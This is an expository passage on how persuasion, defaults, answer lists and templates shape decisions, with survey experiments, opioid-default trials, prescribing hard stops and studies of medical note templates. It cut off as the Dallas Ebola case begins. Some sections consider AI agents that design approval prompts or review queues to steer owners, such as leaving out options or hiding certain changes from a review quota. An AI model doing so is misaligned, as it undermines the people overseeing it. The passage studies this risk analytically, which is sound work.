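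Other models relax the commitment assumption. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank publishes its official report with some probability and otherwise sends whatever message a political leader prefers. Arieli and Stewart remove commitment altogether. Their sender runs experiments in private and then chooses what to reveal, so the receiver must consider what the sender may have hidden. Weaker commitment cannot help the sender when receivers are rational. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their model gives an upper limit, so the prosecutor could not raise the conviction rate above 60% by keeping the freedom to decide later what to reveal.

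In both examples, the outcome depends heavily on how well the designer knows the decision-maker's preferences. If the judge actually required a probability of 0.6, the prosecutor's test would produce no convictions. If the owner's ideal were 45 files, the owner would prefer cancelling to anything above 70, so a proposal of 80 would leave the total at 20.

A designer who is unsure may therefore offer more choice. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020), a proposer offers a menu of options to someone whose ideal it doesn't know. When ideals close to the proposer's are rarer than ideals close to the fallback, the proposer does best by offering everything between the fallback and its own ideal. The other person then often gets exactly what they want, although the proposer wrote the menu. Under other conditions, the proposer does best by offering only its own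 ideal. Proposers also offer less choice when they expect the other person's ideal to be closer to their own.

This creates a difficulty for personal assistants, because an agent that has learned its owner's tastes from hundreds of past approvals has less reason to offer a wide menu than one with a new owner. If the agent knew its owner's ideal exactly, the model of Kartik and colleagues would reduce to Romer and Rosenthal's.

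Neither model can show how often any of this happens, because the payoffs in both are assumptions. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test using Oregon school districts, where the amount a district could raise without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916. Districts with a low base had a worse fallback, so the model predicts that they would later spend more, other things being equal. A comparable test of AI agents would vary what "cancel" does and record whether the agents ask for more when cancelling leaves the user worse off. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) turns Bayesian persuasion into a benchmark for AI models, but the benchmark concerns changes of opinion rather than the design of forms.

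### Competing designers

If one designer can exploit its position, the obvious remedy is to have several. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models funded by different drug companies. Each model's aim combines good treatment for the patient with a bias towards its sponsor's drug. When all the relevant companies take part, the biases cancel out, so the average of the models' aims matches the doctor's aim.

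The general condition is that some weighted mixture of the designers' aims, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's aim. In one version of the model, the user tries out every designer and then works only with the best. If the mixture is always within ε of the user's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no designer can gain by changing its own design, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned designer. In small simulations with up to six designers, adding a second designer usually helped the user considerably.

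Collina and colleagues also tested whether such mixtures exist. They gave a language model 100 wordings of a prompt asking it to rate films as an average viewer would, and compared the results with real viewers' average ratings. The best weighted mixture had about 75% less squared error than the best single wording. A simple average did worse than the best single wording, so pooling several agents' answers without weighting them would not have worked.

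The condition is easy to break. If every company's agent prefers fewer interruptions, the biases don't cancel out and the guarantee no longer holds. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer who care only about the verdict don't meet the condition either, because no mixture of their aims gives any weight to the truth. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work in which directly opposed senders reveal everything, but that result requires a technical condition that fails whenever there are more possible situations than actions, as is nearly always the case for a prompt with two buttons.

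Competition works differently when designers want to be chosen regardless of what the user then decides. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but senders reach full disclosure only as that number approaches infinity. An owner choosing between two or three suppliers might get better evidence than from one, but not all of it. Users must also be able to judge what each supplier gives them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes users draw the right conclusions and designers find the equilibrium of a very complex game.

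### Overseers with their own test

The judge does much better if she can order a test of her own. Suppose a perfect test costs her 0.1, where a correct verdict is worth 1. If a defendant flagged by the prosecutor's test is only 50% likely to be guilty, she will order her own test, because it removes a 50% chance of a mistake. The prosecutor can prevent this only by designing a test whose flagged defendants are at least 90% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor's best design now flags the 30 guilty defendants and about 3 innocent ones. The judge convicts a third of defendants instead of 60%, gets about 97% of verdicts right, and never has to order her own test.

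Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, show more generally that the sender can do no better than to provide enough information that the receiver never wants to look for more. The threat of checking hurts the sender, but it doesn't always help the receiver. As Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) explain in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, making checking easier cannot hurt the receiver in the earlier model when there are two states of the world and two actions, as in the judge's case, but it can when there are more actions.

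Lukyanov and Safaryan find that cheaper checking can do harm even in the simple case if providing information costs the sender something. For some levels of cost, it leads the sender to stop providing information altogether. Receivers then check more often but still end up less informed and worse off, and the sender loses too. A company that gave its reviewers a better inspection tool would therefore need to watch whether the agent's explanations became less informative, because the increase in inspections would look like an improvement.

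An overseer can also commit to a decision rule before the designer chooses the evidence. The judge could announce that she will acquit anyone whose guilt is not certain, and the prosecutor would then have to provide a perfect test. But if no perfect test exists, she would have to acquit everyone. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, study the case where the receiver knows neither the sender's bias nor what evidence the sender could provide, and find that the rule with the best worst-case outcome is a quota.

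For the agent that sorts file changes, the owner might decide to review 28 out of every 100, regardless of their labels. The agent can no longer reduce the number of reviews, so if it cares at all about preventing harm, it will send the 28 most worrying changes. But because the quota is fixed, at least 12 harmful changes will get through in a week with 40. The quota also works only against a general preference for fewer reviews, so an agent that wanted to hide one particular kind of change could still leave those out of the 28.

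### Open amendment

The edit button in the archiving example restores the owner's ideal because the owner knows that 50 is possible and can type it. Amendment is less useful when only the agent knows the alternatives. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies an agent that can hide feasible options but can't invent false ones, like a civil servant who knows which reforms would work and mentions only some of them. Someone who reads such a list can judge every option on it correctly and still miss the best one because the agent left it out.

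Gan and Li's remedy is again a rule announced in advance. If the overseer knows what the agent could have proposed, the rule can punish any omission with the outcome the agent likes least among those available without its help. If the overseer doesn't know, the rule must ensure that the agent never does better by proposing less, and the best rule then sometimes gives the agent no extra reward for a better proposal. Gan and Li assume that agents can be ranked, with a more capable agent having every option of a less capable one and some more.

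They also find that the overseer does better, on average, when more options are available without the agent. For the archiving prompt, this could mean a full file list that the owner can open, sort and archive from directly.

Finer options can also weaken the designer's power over evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the sender's gain may become arbitrarily small as the number of possible actions grows. The prosecutor gains because the judge gives the same verdict to a defendant whose guilt is just probable enough for conviction as to one who is certainly guilty. An owner who can approve a doubtful change for only one folder, or for one day, can treat it differently from a change that is certainly safe.

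## Experiments on answer options, defaults and forced fields

People filling in real forms are often less sure of what they want than the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who know before they see the ballot. The form can influence what people decide as well as what they can record. Survey researchers measure this influence with the *split-ballot test*, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. Because the groups are chosen at random, a large difference between the answers of large groups comes from the different versions.

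### Listing an answer

In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a split-ballot test that asked people what they most wanted from a job. One group chose from a card with five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The other group answered in their own words, and nearly 60% of their answers were not on the card. The *Wiki surveys* section of the online textbook *Bit by Bit* reproduces both versions of the question.

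Listing an answer can also make people far more likely to give it. *Other Problems with Polls* summarises another of Schuman and Presser's comparisons, about the most important thing to prepare children for life. "To think for themselves" was chosen by 61.5% of people when it was on a list, but mentioned by only 4.6% when there was no list. The list may have reminded people of something they valued but would not have thought of in time, or it may have given an attractive phrase to people who had no firm view. Some people in the open group may also have meant the same thing but used words that the researchers counted under another heading. The closed question was the better measure if the list worked as a reminder, and the worse one if it supplied the opinion, but the totals can't be used to tell which happened.

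For some questions, a researcher can check which version gets more accurate answers. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) separates factual questions, where each person has a true value, from non-factual ones. A question about the shopkeeper's missing £400 is factual, and the answer can be checked against the till and the receipts. If an agent asks which of three designs the shopkeeper likes best, the shopkeeper may have no settled preference to compare the answer with.

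Even with an "other" option, the listed answers can strongly influence what people choose. Schuman and Scott (1987) asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. When the question was open, fewer than 3% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. When another group heard those four problems listed, about 60% chose one of them, although the question told them they could name a different problem. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern after the 2008 presidential election, when it asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was one of five listed answers, 58% chose it, compared with 35% who named it without a list. Only 8% of the people who heard the list gave an answer that was not on it, compared with 43% of those asked the open question.

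Software can add an "Other" box to every question an agent writes, but many people will not use it. One explanation, which the psychologist Norbert Schwarz describes and survey researchers call *question constraint*, is that people assume they have to work within the answers they are given. Effort probably matters too, because choosing a listed answer is easier than writing one.

Effortmark's *Book review* quotes Schuman and Presser's view that the results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions". Schuman and Presser found that the wording of an open question can also unintentionally restrict answers, and saw no way to discover this except by comparing open and closed versions.

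People are more likely to opt out of a question when opting out is a listed answer. George Bishop, a researcher at the University of Cincinnati, asked people about repealing "the 1975 public affairs act", which did not exist. According to *Other Problems with Polls*, about a third gave an opinion for or against. When Bishop offered "no opinion" as an answer, the share fell to 10% or less. Presumably many people assumed that a researcher would only ask about a real law. A user whose agent asks whether to "keep legacy sync enabled" may reason the same way and pick yes or no without knowing what legacy sync is.

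Bishop's exit option was a ready-made answer, whereas Schuman and Scott's required people to think of a problem themselves. No experiment described here compares the two directly, and the questions differed in other ways. But the contrast suggests that the option "this figure is wrong" would have been more useful on the shopkeeper's list than an empty box marked "Other".

### The range of a scale

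A scale can influence people even when every possible answer fits somewhere on it. Schwarz and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, asked people how much television they watched each day, in two experiments with 132 adults and 79 employees. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". Among the adults, 16.2% of those given the low scale reported watching more than two and a half hours, the only boundary the scales share, compared with 37.5% of those given the high scale.

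Few people keep count of their viewing, so they have to estimate. Schwarz (1991) explains that they use the scale to do this, assuming that the researcher knows how common the behaviour is and has put the average person near the middle. Someone who thinks of themselves as a fairly ordinary viewer will choose a middle answer, whichever scale they see. People also use the scale to compare themselves with others, which can change their answers to later questions.

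The numbers printed beside a rating scale can affect how people answer. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues asked a representative sample of German adults to rate their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent points, −5 to 0, probably because respondents took 0 out of 10 to mean an absence of success and −5 to mean failure.

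Vera Toepoel and colleagues at Tilburg University note that researchers often choose such ranges based on knowledge or intuition. When an AI agent chooses them, their effect probably depends on what people think the agent knows. A user who believes it has read thousands of similar cases might treat its ranges as better information than those in a stranger's questionnaire, while one who thinks it made the numbers up might ignore what they imply. These experiments don't test this, because the participants were answering human researchers.

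### Preset quantities

Many American doctors prescribe with software that fills in a default number of tablets. Patients often keep unused opioid painkillers, which they or others may later misuse, so hospitals have tried lowering the default for these drugs. Doctors can still enter a different number.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 21,331 patients at 36 primary care and emergency sites in the Bronx. At half the sites, new opioid prescriptions started at 10 tablets. The other sites kept their old settings, which were usually 30 tablets or a blank field. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at sites with the new default, but it also rose from 28.4% to 36.0% at the other sites, because doctors were already becoming more cautious.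 After adjusting for differences between the sites, the researchers attributed 7.6 percentage points of the increase to the default, along with a fall of 2.1 tablets in the average prescription. A before-and-after comparison at only the sites with the new default would have suggested an increase about twice as large.

After 30 days, patients at the sites with the new default had received 2.7 fewer tablets on average, including repeat prescriptions, but the total strength of their opioids was not significantly lower. Overall, they were no more likely to need another prescription or an emergency visit. However, the default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 percentage points higher for patients on stronger opioids than for those on weaker ones, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but setting the same default number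 of tablets for every patient could easily leave those in the most pain with too few.

A trial by Montoy and colleagues (2020) varied the default more finely. NEJM Journal Watch reports that two Californian emergency departments switched every four weeks, in random order, between defaults of 5, 10 and 15 opioid tablets and a blank field. The analysis covered 4,320 prescriptions. Each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, according to The Hospitalist. At that rate, raising the default by 10 would add only about two tablets, so doctors' own decisions offset most of the change. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount Prescribed Opioids* reports that a default of 5 led to smaller prescriptions than 10, 15 or 20 did, but that in one comparison the lower default produced larger prescriptions.

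Studies without randomisation often report bigger changes. In *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018) followed two emergency departments that replaced manual entry with a default of 10 tablets. Prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3% of the total, while those for 11 to 19 tablets fell from 33.5% to 20.1%. In *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) studied 237 young patients having their tonsils removed. The hospital cut the default from 30 doses to 12, based on how many doses earlier patients had taken, and the prescribing outcome changed by 46 percentage points relative to a comparison group. The lack of randomisation may not fully explain why this change was bigger than in the Bronx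 trial, since 12 doses suited one operation, while the Bronx default had to cover every kind of acute pain.

Removing a default has given less consistent results. Bachhuber and colleagues cite two earlier studies with mixed findings. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that prescribing fell at one emergency department after it removed a preset quantity. The study compared the four months before with the four months after, so it has the weakness that the Bronx trial showed in before-and-after comparisons.

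A default saves the doctor a little typing, and it may also look like the hospital's recommendation. Either could change what doctors prescribe, but the two would lead to different behaviour among doctors who replace the default. If it only saves effort, these doctors should enter the same quantity as before. If it also works as a hint, their quantities should move towards it, so a doctor who used to enter 30 tablets might enter 20 under a lower default. The average changes in these trials cannot distinguish the two effects. The difference matters when an AI system designs the form, because making the answer easier to edit would weaken the effect of saved typing but not the effect of the hint.

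### Making people stop

A hard stop has a stronger effect than a default because it removes the option to continue. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a hard stop at two hospitals in Philadelphia. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The usual safeguard was a phone call from a pharmacist. The researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to a new on-screen block and 986 to the usual phone calls.

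When a clinician in the first group ordered the second drug, the computer blocked the order and displayed instructions to stop the other drug or, if the antibiotic was urgent, to contact the pharmacy. Clinicians could bypass the block without contacting the pharmacy only by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one type of pneumonia, which they did for seven alerts. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians met this criterion after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when a clinician in the other group would have triggered an alert. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block.

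The block also delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive preventive treatment with it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four was harmed. The university's ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial after about six months. The board had initially been so sure the block would work that it questioned the ethics of withholding it from half the clinicians.

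The study counted it as a success when a doctor did not reorder within ten minutes, whether the doctor had given up on a dangerous combination or on a drug the patient urgently needed. This measure could not have revealed the four delays, which the researchers found because they checked every month for specific kinds of harm. They did not establish how many cases of bleeding the block prevented, so it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm.

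Forcing a response without removing any options may achieve nothing. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a milder alert on 1,963 clinicians. The alert concerned warfarin taken with a common group of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to it but could still go ahead with the order. They dropped the order after 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% of ordinary alerts that required no response, a difference well within chance. The two trials involved different drugs, so they do not isolate the effect of the block, but they give a reason to doubt that a compulsory "I have reviewed this" box makes anyone review more.

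Alerts in general have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It singles out the treatment delays in Philadelphia and another study in which infections rose after an alert encouraged surgeons to shorten courses of antibiotics. In both cases the alert changed prescribing as its designers intended, but a later outcome got worse.

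### When a language model writes the question

Experiments that compare people's answers to AI-written and human-written questions are still scarce, and some tests compare only what people think of the questions. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a survey on political trust and adapt an American climate survey for South Africa. The 118 South African participants rated the adapted questions as slightly clearer and less biased than the originals. In the study on political trust, which had 238 American participants, a second stage used models to play respondents and suggest corrections. One suggestion was to replace the statement that Congress acts in the best interests of citizens with the statement that it "consistently prioritizes citizens' best interests over political agendas".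 Fewer people would probably agree with this stronger claim, so a researcher who accepted the correction might record a fall in trust that came from the wording, and ratings of clarity would not reveal the error.

In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (2025), Austin, Hohe and colleagues randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to five versions of a survey on immigration and tariffs. People wrote the main questions, and in three versions an AI interviewer added its own follow-up questions. Participants gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs when the AI asked than when they saw a fixed "Why do you hold this position?"

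The AI interview also affected participants' ratings. Those who talked to the AI before rating the immigration policy were more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. There was no such effect for tariffs. The cause of the immigration effect is uncertain, because this group also read a sentence asking them to sum up now that they had "thought it through", and no group answered a fixed question about its views before rating the policy. Other participants rated the policies, talked to the AI, and rated them again later. Compared with people who had no follow-up, the share who changed their answer was 13 percentage points higher for immigration and 8 points higher for tariffs. Among people who answered a fixed question instead, it was 6 points higher for immigration and 3 points higher for tariffs, though the tariff difference could be chance.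 Answers also became slightly more extreme after the AI interview, by about 0.06 points for immigration and 0.05 for tariffs. Much of this may come from having to explain one's views, whether or not an AI writes the questions.

A different risk appears when a model interprets a person's words and asks them to confirm its interpretation. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2024 experiment with about 1,800 people, which used a now very old model from the GPT-3 family. In one condition, people answered in their own words, and the chatbot assigned a category and asked whether it was correct. Three people later coded 100 answers to each question. The table shows how often the respondents and the coders agreed with the chatbot's categories.

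| Question | Respondents agreed | Human coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% |
| Economy good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to *acquiescence*, the tendency to say yes. Some of the agreement may be justified, because respondents know what they meant better than a coder does, but this explanation is less convincing for a factual question like the preferred news source, where the gap was largest. Respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders applied it to between 10% and 40% of answers. These errors did not greatly distort the overall totals, which resembled those from the other versions of the survey, but an individual's confirmed record could still be wrong. The researchers suggest showing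 the chatbot's category as one suggestion in a list, which would make other answers as easy to choose as "yes".

Suggested answers also influence people whose job is to judge. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, and some of them saw a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and their labels moved towards the model's. Saving time therefore doesn't explain this shift well, and people probably treated the suggestions as hints. Language models scored better when graded against these labels than against labels from people working alone. A company that asks reviewers to confirm its agent's categories could overestimate the agent's accuracy in the same way.

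### Time and motive

Randomized experiments give strong evidence that forms change answers, but the size of the effect varies widely. Listing an answer changed responses to a question about children by 57 percentage points, a new default changed opioid prescribing by less than 8, and the milder warfarin alert had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that doctors have training, habits and a patient in front of them, while a survey respondent may never have considered the question before. An approval prompt could resemble either situation, depending on whether the user understands the action it describes.

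Most of these tests ended within minutes, and in the longer ones the effect faded in one case and grew in another. In Philadelphia, the hard stop's effect was largest in the first three months and then shrank steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. In the Bronx, the share of small prescriptions rose by a further 2 percentage points after the first six months. Bachhuber and colleagues followed their sites for only 18 months after the change, and the number on the screen stayed the same throughout. An agent could instead rewrite its questions every week based on how people answered the previous ones.

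The researchers also either had no stake in which answer people gave or were trying to protect patients, whereas commercial designers may have other aims. *Other Problems with Polls* discusses a poll of doctors that favoured Bayer's aspirin, and what would have happened if the options had included a cheap generic brand. A drug company could use the default from Montoy's trial in the opposite direction, to sell more tablets. It could also test hundreds of versions and keep the most effective. These experiments compared only a handful, so their results are not an upper limit on what a motivated designer could achieve. People who knew about the motive might resist the hints, but a form does not usually show who chose its options or why.

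## Studies of templates in medical records

A medical note describes a visit that somebody else can watch or record, so researchers can sometimes check its accuracy, which they often can't do with survey answers. Two research teams have done this in American clinics where templates are common. Others have studied how templates change the records and the behaviour of the people who fill them in.

### How a template works

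A *note template* is a form for writing up a medical visit. The simplest kind supplies headings such as "medications" and "plan", and the clinician writes free text under each. Others have drop-down lists and checkboxes, so the computer can store each answer as a separate item of data. *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality* (Ebbers, Kool and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch cancer centre where software can reuse these items to write a referral letter, prepare a set of orders or update a quality report.

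A template can also supply part of the text. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) studied clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where clinicians can select a template that inserts generic examination findings, or one that copies in the patient's medications, allergies and recent test results from elsewhere in the record. Inserted text such as "lungs clear" is a default, like the preset number of tablets on a prescription, so it can appear in the record whether or not the doctor listened to the patient's chest.

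Some systems also have hard stops, in the form of fields that the clinician must complete before closing the record.

### More complete records

Ebbers and colleagues compared 144 notes written before two Dutch cancer centres adopted structured forms with 144 written afterwards. Clinicians from each centre rated the other centre's notes on a 100-point scale, and the average score rose from 64.4 to 77.2. The score for allergies and bad reactions to drugs rose the most, from 25.6 to 84.7. Notes of first consultations became 45% longer and follow-up notes 53% longer, yet the raters judged them less redundant. Scores for physical findings, medications and the plan of care did not change significantly.

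At one centre the two sets of notes were six years apart, so other changes could explain the improvement there. At the other, the gap was less than a year and the notes still improved by about 15 points. The raters could often tell which notes came from the new forms, which may have influenced their ratings. They also saw only the notes, so a tidy description of an examination that never took place could have earned a high score.

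*The Analyzation of Change in Documentation* (Wurster, Fütterer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of hospitals that replaced paper records with electronic ones. Eleven found only improvements, and the other six found mixed results or no change. In a Saudi hospital, referral forms for medical imaging became more legible and more complete. A comparison of more than 20,000 documents in a South African trauma hospital found that electronic notes were also more complete, probably because some fields were compulsory.

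The stronger studies in this review were less favourable, with mixed results in four of the five rated highest for quality. Jang and colleagues found that electronic anaesthesia records were more complete only for items the computer filled in automatically. Yadav and colleagues compared descriptions of the physical examination in 500 American progress notes and found that the electronic notes were more complete but also more often wrong, which a hospital measuring only completeness would have missed.

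*Effectiveness and perceptions of using templates in long-term condition reviews* (Morrissey, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of templates for regular check-ups of people with conditions such as asthma and diabetes. Eleven of 14 quantitative studies reported better recording of key measures. In one, the share of records showing that the patient had received an asthma action plan rose from 10% to 74%, although another study found no significant difference. Only one study measured patients' health, and it found no effect. This is too little evidence to conclude that templates do not help patients. But if a template only leads clinicians to record care they were already giving, it will improve the records without making patients healthier.

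### Findings that nobody observed

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) is a study of nine emergency doctors in training during 180 visits at two American hospitals. Observers noted each physical examination and made audio recordings. The doctors knew someone was watching but believed the study was about how they spent their time. When they learned its real purpose, three of the original 12 withdrew their data.

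The researchers checked two parts of each note. The first was the *review of systems*, in which a doctor asks about symptoms in each part of the body in turn. The typical note listed 14 body systems, but the typical recording included questions or remarks about only five. Using the recordings, the researchers confirmed 38.5% of all the systems listed. The second part was the physical examination, where observers confirmed 53.2% of the entries they could check.

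In 55% of the notes, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent, and the researchers counted this as a claim to have covered all 14. When they counted only the systems that doctors had listed individually, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. The blanket statement explains some of the mismatch, but nearly half of the individual entries still had no support in the recording.

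Most of the unsupported entries concerned parts of the body unrelated to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary problems, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 recorded ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with only three of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals. This makes the errors less dangerous during that visit, but a doctor who reads the note a year later, when the patient has an ear problem, can't tell which findings were real. Observers also could not confirm four of 38 heart and lung examinations in patients with chest pain or breathlessness, where the findings were directly relevant to the complaint.

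Weiner and colleagues recorded 49 primary care visits with 11 Veterans Affairs clinicians and had reviewers compare each transcript with the note. Close to half of the notes contained information or observations that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but did not. A transcript can miss a silent examination, so some of these entries may have been true. The same notes scored 4.6 out of 5 for internal consistency and 4.5 for comprehensibility, so a supervisor who read only the notes would probably have thought them good.

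### Billing, workload and copying

Weiner and colleagues consider templates a likely contributor to the unverified entries, but they did not compare notes written with and without one. Clinicians have other reasons to document work they didn't do. In 1995 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, tied doctors' payments to what they documented. Berdahl and colleagues took their list of body systems for the physical examination from those rules. A doctor paid under such rules would have a reason to list extra systems even without a template, and prefilled text lets them do so with one click. The study measured the combined result and can't show how much each cause contributed.

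The study offers some evidence about workload. The same doctors worked at both hospitals, and human scribes helped write nearly all the notes at one and none at the other. If doctors recorded false findings mainly because they lacked time to type, the notes written with scribes should have been more accurate. The confirmed share of the review of systems was 36.7% with scribes and 40.1% without, and the shares for the physical examination differed by less than a percentage point. Help with typing did not solve the problem, though the study was too small to detect modest differences.

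Copying in medical records began before structured forms. In *Exploring Physicians' Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text*, a study of a Norwegian hospital, Golburean, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) quote a doctor who said that under the previous, mostly free-text system, doctors copied the medication list from one note to the next and hoped it was correct.

A change of software in a single clinic gives a better idea of the effect of the template itself. In *The effect of electronic health record software design on resident documentation*, Rodriguez Torres, Huang and colleagues (2017) examined the charts of 331 patients with dry eyes at a clinic in Detroit and counted how many of 30 recommended items the trainee doctors had documented. The average ranged from 67.4% to 73.6% and changed significantly when the clinic moved to a new version of its software, though the doctors' growing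 experience could explain part of this. A cleaner test, which none of the studies described here ran, would randomly give clinicians a prefilled or a blank examination section under the same payment rules and record their visits.

### The patient's own account

When patients raise subjects that the clinician did not plan to discuss, the notes often omit them. In the Veterans Affairs study, 92% of notes included the psychological or social issues that the clinician had raised, but only 45% included those the patient had raised. For biomedical issues, the figures were 49% and 31%. Lack of space can't be the reason, because every note was free text and the templates were optional. Weiner and colleagues suggest three possible causes, all of which would remain if the template were removed: clinicians may not recognise a patient's hint as a problem, may forget it before they write the note, or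 may consider it somebody else's job.

In mental health care, where much of the useful information is a story about how a person's troubles developed, the loss of information is more closely tied to the form. *Impact of Electronic Health Records on Information Practices in Mental Health Contexts* (Kariotis, Prictor and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies. Electronic records were generally more complete and legible than paper ones, but their structured fields often did not suit what clinicians needed to write. Some clinicians put the information in free-text boxes, or even in spaces meant for laboratory results.

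An overseer who relies on the structured fields can miss most of the cases. In one study in the review, Gleeson and colleagues found 119 mental health diagnoses by reading the records, but only nine had a diagnostic code. Gibson and colleagues found that clinicians may also misinterpret missing information. For example, if the record does not mention that a patient has stopped taking their medicine, a reader may assume that the patient is still taking it.

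Kariotis and colleagues also describe clinicians who toned down sensitive information or kept it in a separate record. On paper, they had been able to write tentative ideas before reaching a judgment, but an electronic entry seemed final and permanent. These problems come partly from who can read the record, so better headings would not remove them. Only four of the 40 studies involved people who used the services, so the evidence comes mostly from staff.

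A template can shape the conversation with a patient as well as the note. Morrissey and colleagues reviewed 12 interview and observation studies, ten of them British, and found that health professionals tended to put the template's questions before the patient's. When patients went off topic, some nurses looked at the screen or turned their whole body towards it to bring them back to the next item. Some practices secured their income by completing templates, so the pressure was also financial.

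One template in the review began by asking patients which health problem they most wanted to work on over the next few months. Patients and staff both valued this question. It added one field to the form, which suggests that the order and choice of questions matter at least as much as whether there is a template.

### Who follows the template and who works around it

Nurses and healthcare assistants in the British studies felt they had to "obey" templates, while family doctors were happier to override them. Two interview studies from 2025 suggest that experience and authority both affect how willing staff are to override a template.

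*Primary Care Nurses' Experiences of Structured Documentation* (Dalsten Hjort, Hammar and Myrberg, 2025) reports interviews with nine Swedish nurses who used a template for patients with chronic lung disease. Most liked it. On stressful days it reminded them to ask about smoking or check oxygen levels, and it gave them clear guidelines to cite when they disagreed with a doctor. New nurses went through every item because they did not yet know which ones mattered. One recalled asking every patient about allergies when she was new, although exposure to harmful substances at work was more important. Experienced nurses felt free to skip items and ask their own questions.

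The nurses did not think every subject suited fixed answers. One rejected the idea of asking a person in crisis whether they had suicidal thoughts, "yes or no". The template had a separate item for the patient's identity, but few nurses reported asking patients to identify themselves. Most relied on the patient having checked in at reception. One nurse said the wrong patient had sometimes come into the room, although staff usually noticed very quickly.

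Golburean and colleagues observed 12 doctors and interviewed ten in the surgical department of the Norwegian hospital, which had recently adopted a more structured system. Most still preferred free text because it was faster and gave them a better overview of a patient. Some parts of the software required standardised information, and the researchers suggest that doctors short of time may click through these steps. One doctor could not record where in the body a deep fatty tumour was, so he put the location in his daily notes. Several had written their own templates for common operations, as many as 20 in one case. These saved time and worked as checklists, but their contents were free text, so nobody could search them as data.

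Workarounds of this kind can make the official fields less useful for everyone. The new system automatically displayed a list of each patient's medical problems, but many doctors did not fill it in, so their colleagues stopped relying on it. One doctor said that "the patient looks healthy on paper" while the old notes describe many illnesses. An administrator who counted illnesses from the list would count too few.

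Both studies were small and relied on volunteers, and each covered a different profession in a different country. Still, they suggest that tests of a new form may miss its faults, because the people best able to see that a question is wrong may work around it without telling the designer. Newcomers may follow the form exactly, and their records will look the most orderly.

### The Dallas Ebola case

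On the night of 25 September 2014, Thomas Eric Duncan went to the emergency department of Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas with a fever, a headache and abdominal pain. *Ebola Virus Disease Cluster in the United States* (Chevalier, Chung and colleagues, 2014) reports that he had arrived from Liberia five days earlier. A nurse recorded that he had come from Africa. A doctor diagnosed sinusitis and sent him home with antibiotics. Duncan returned by ambulance on 28 September and died of Ebola on 8 October. Two nurses who treated him during his second stay caught the disease.

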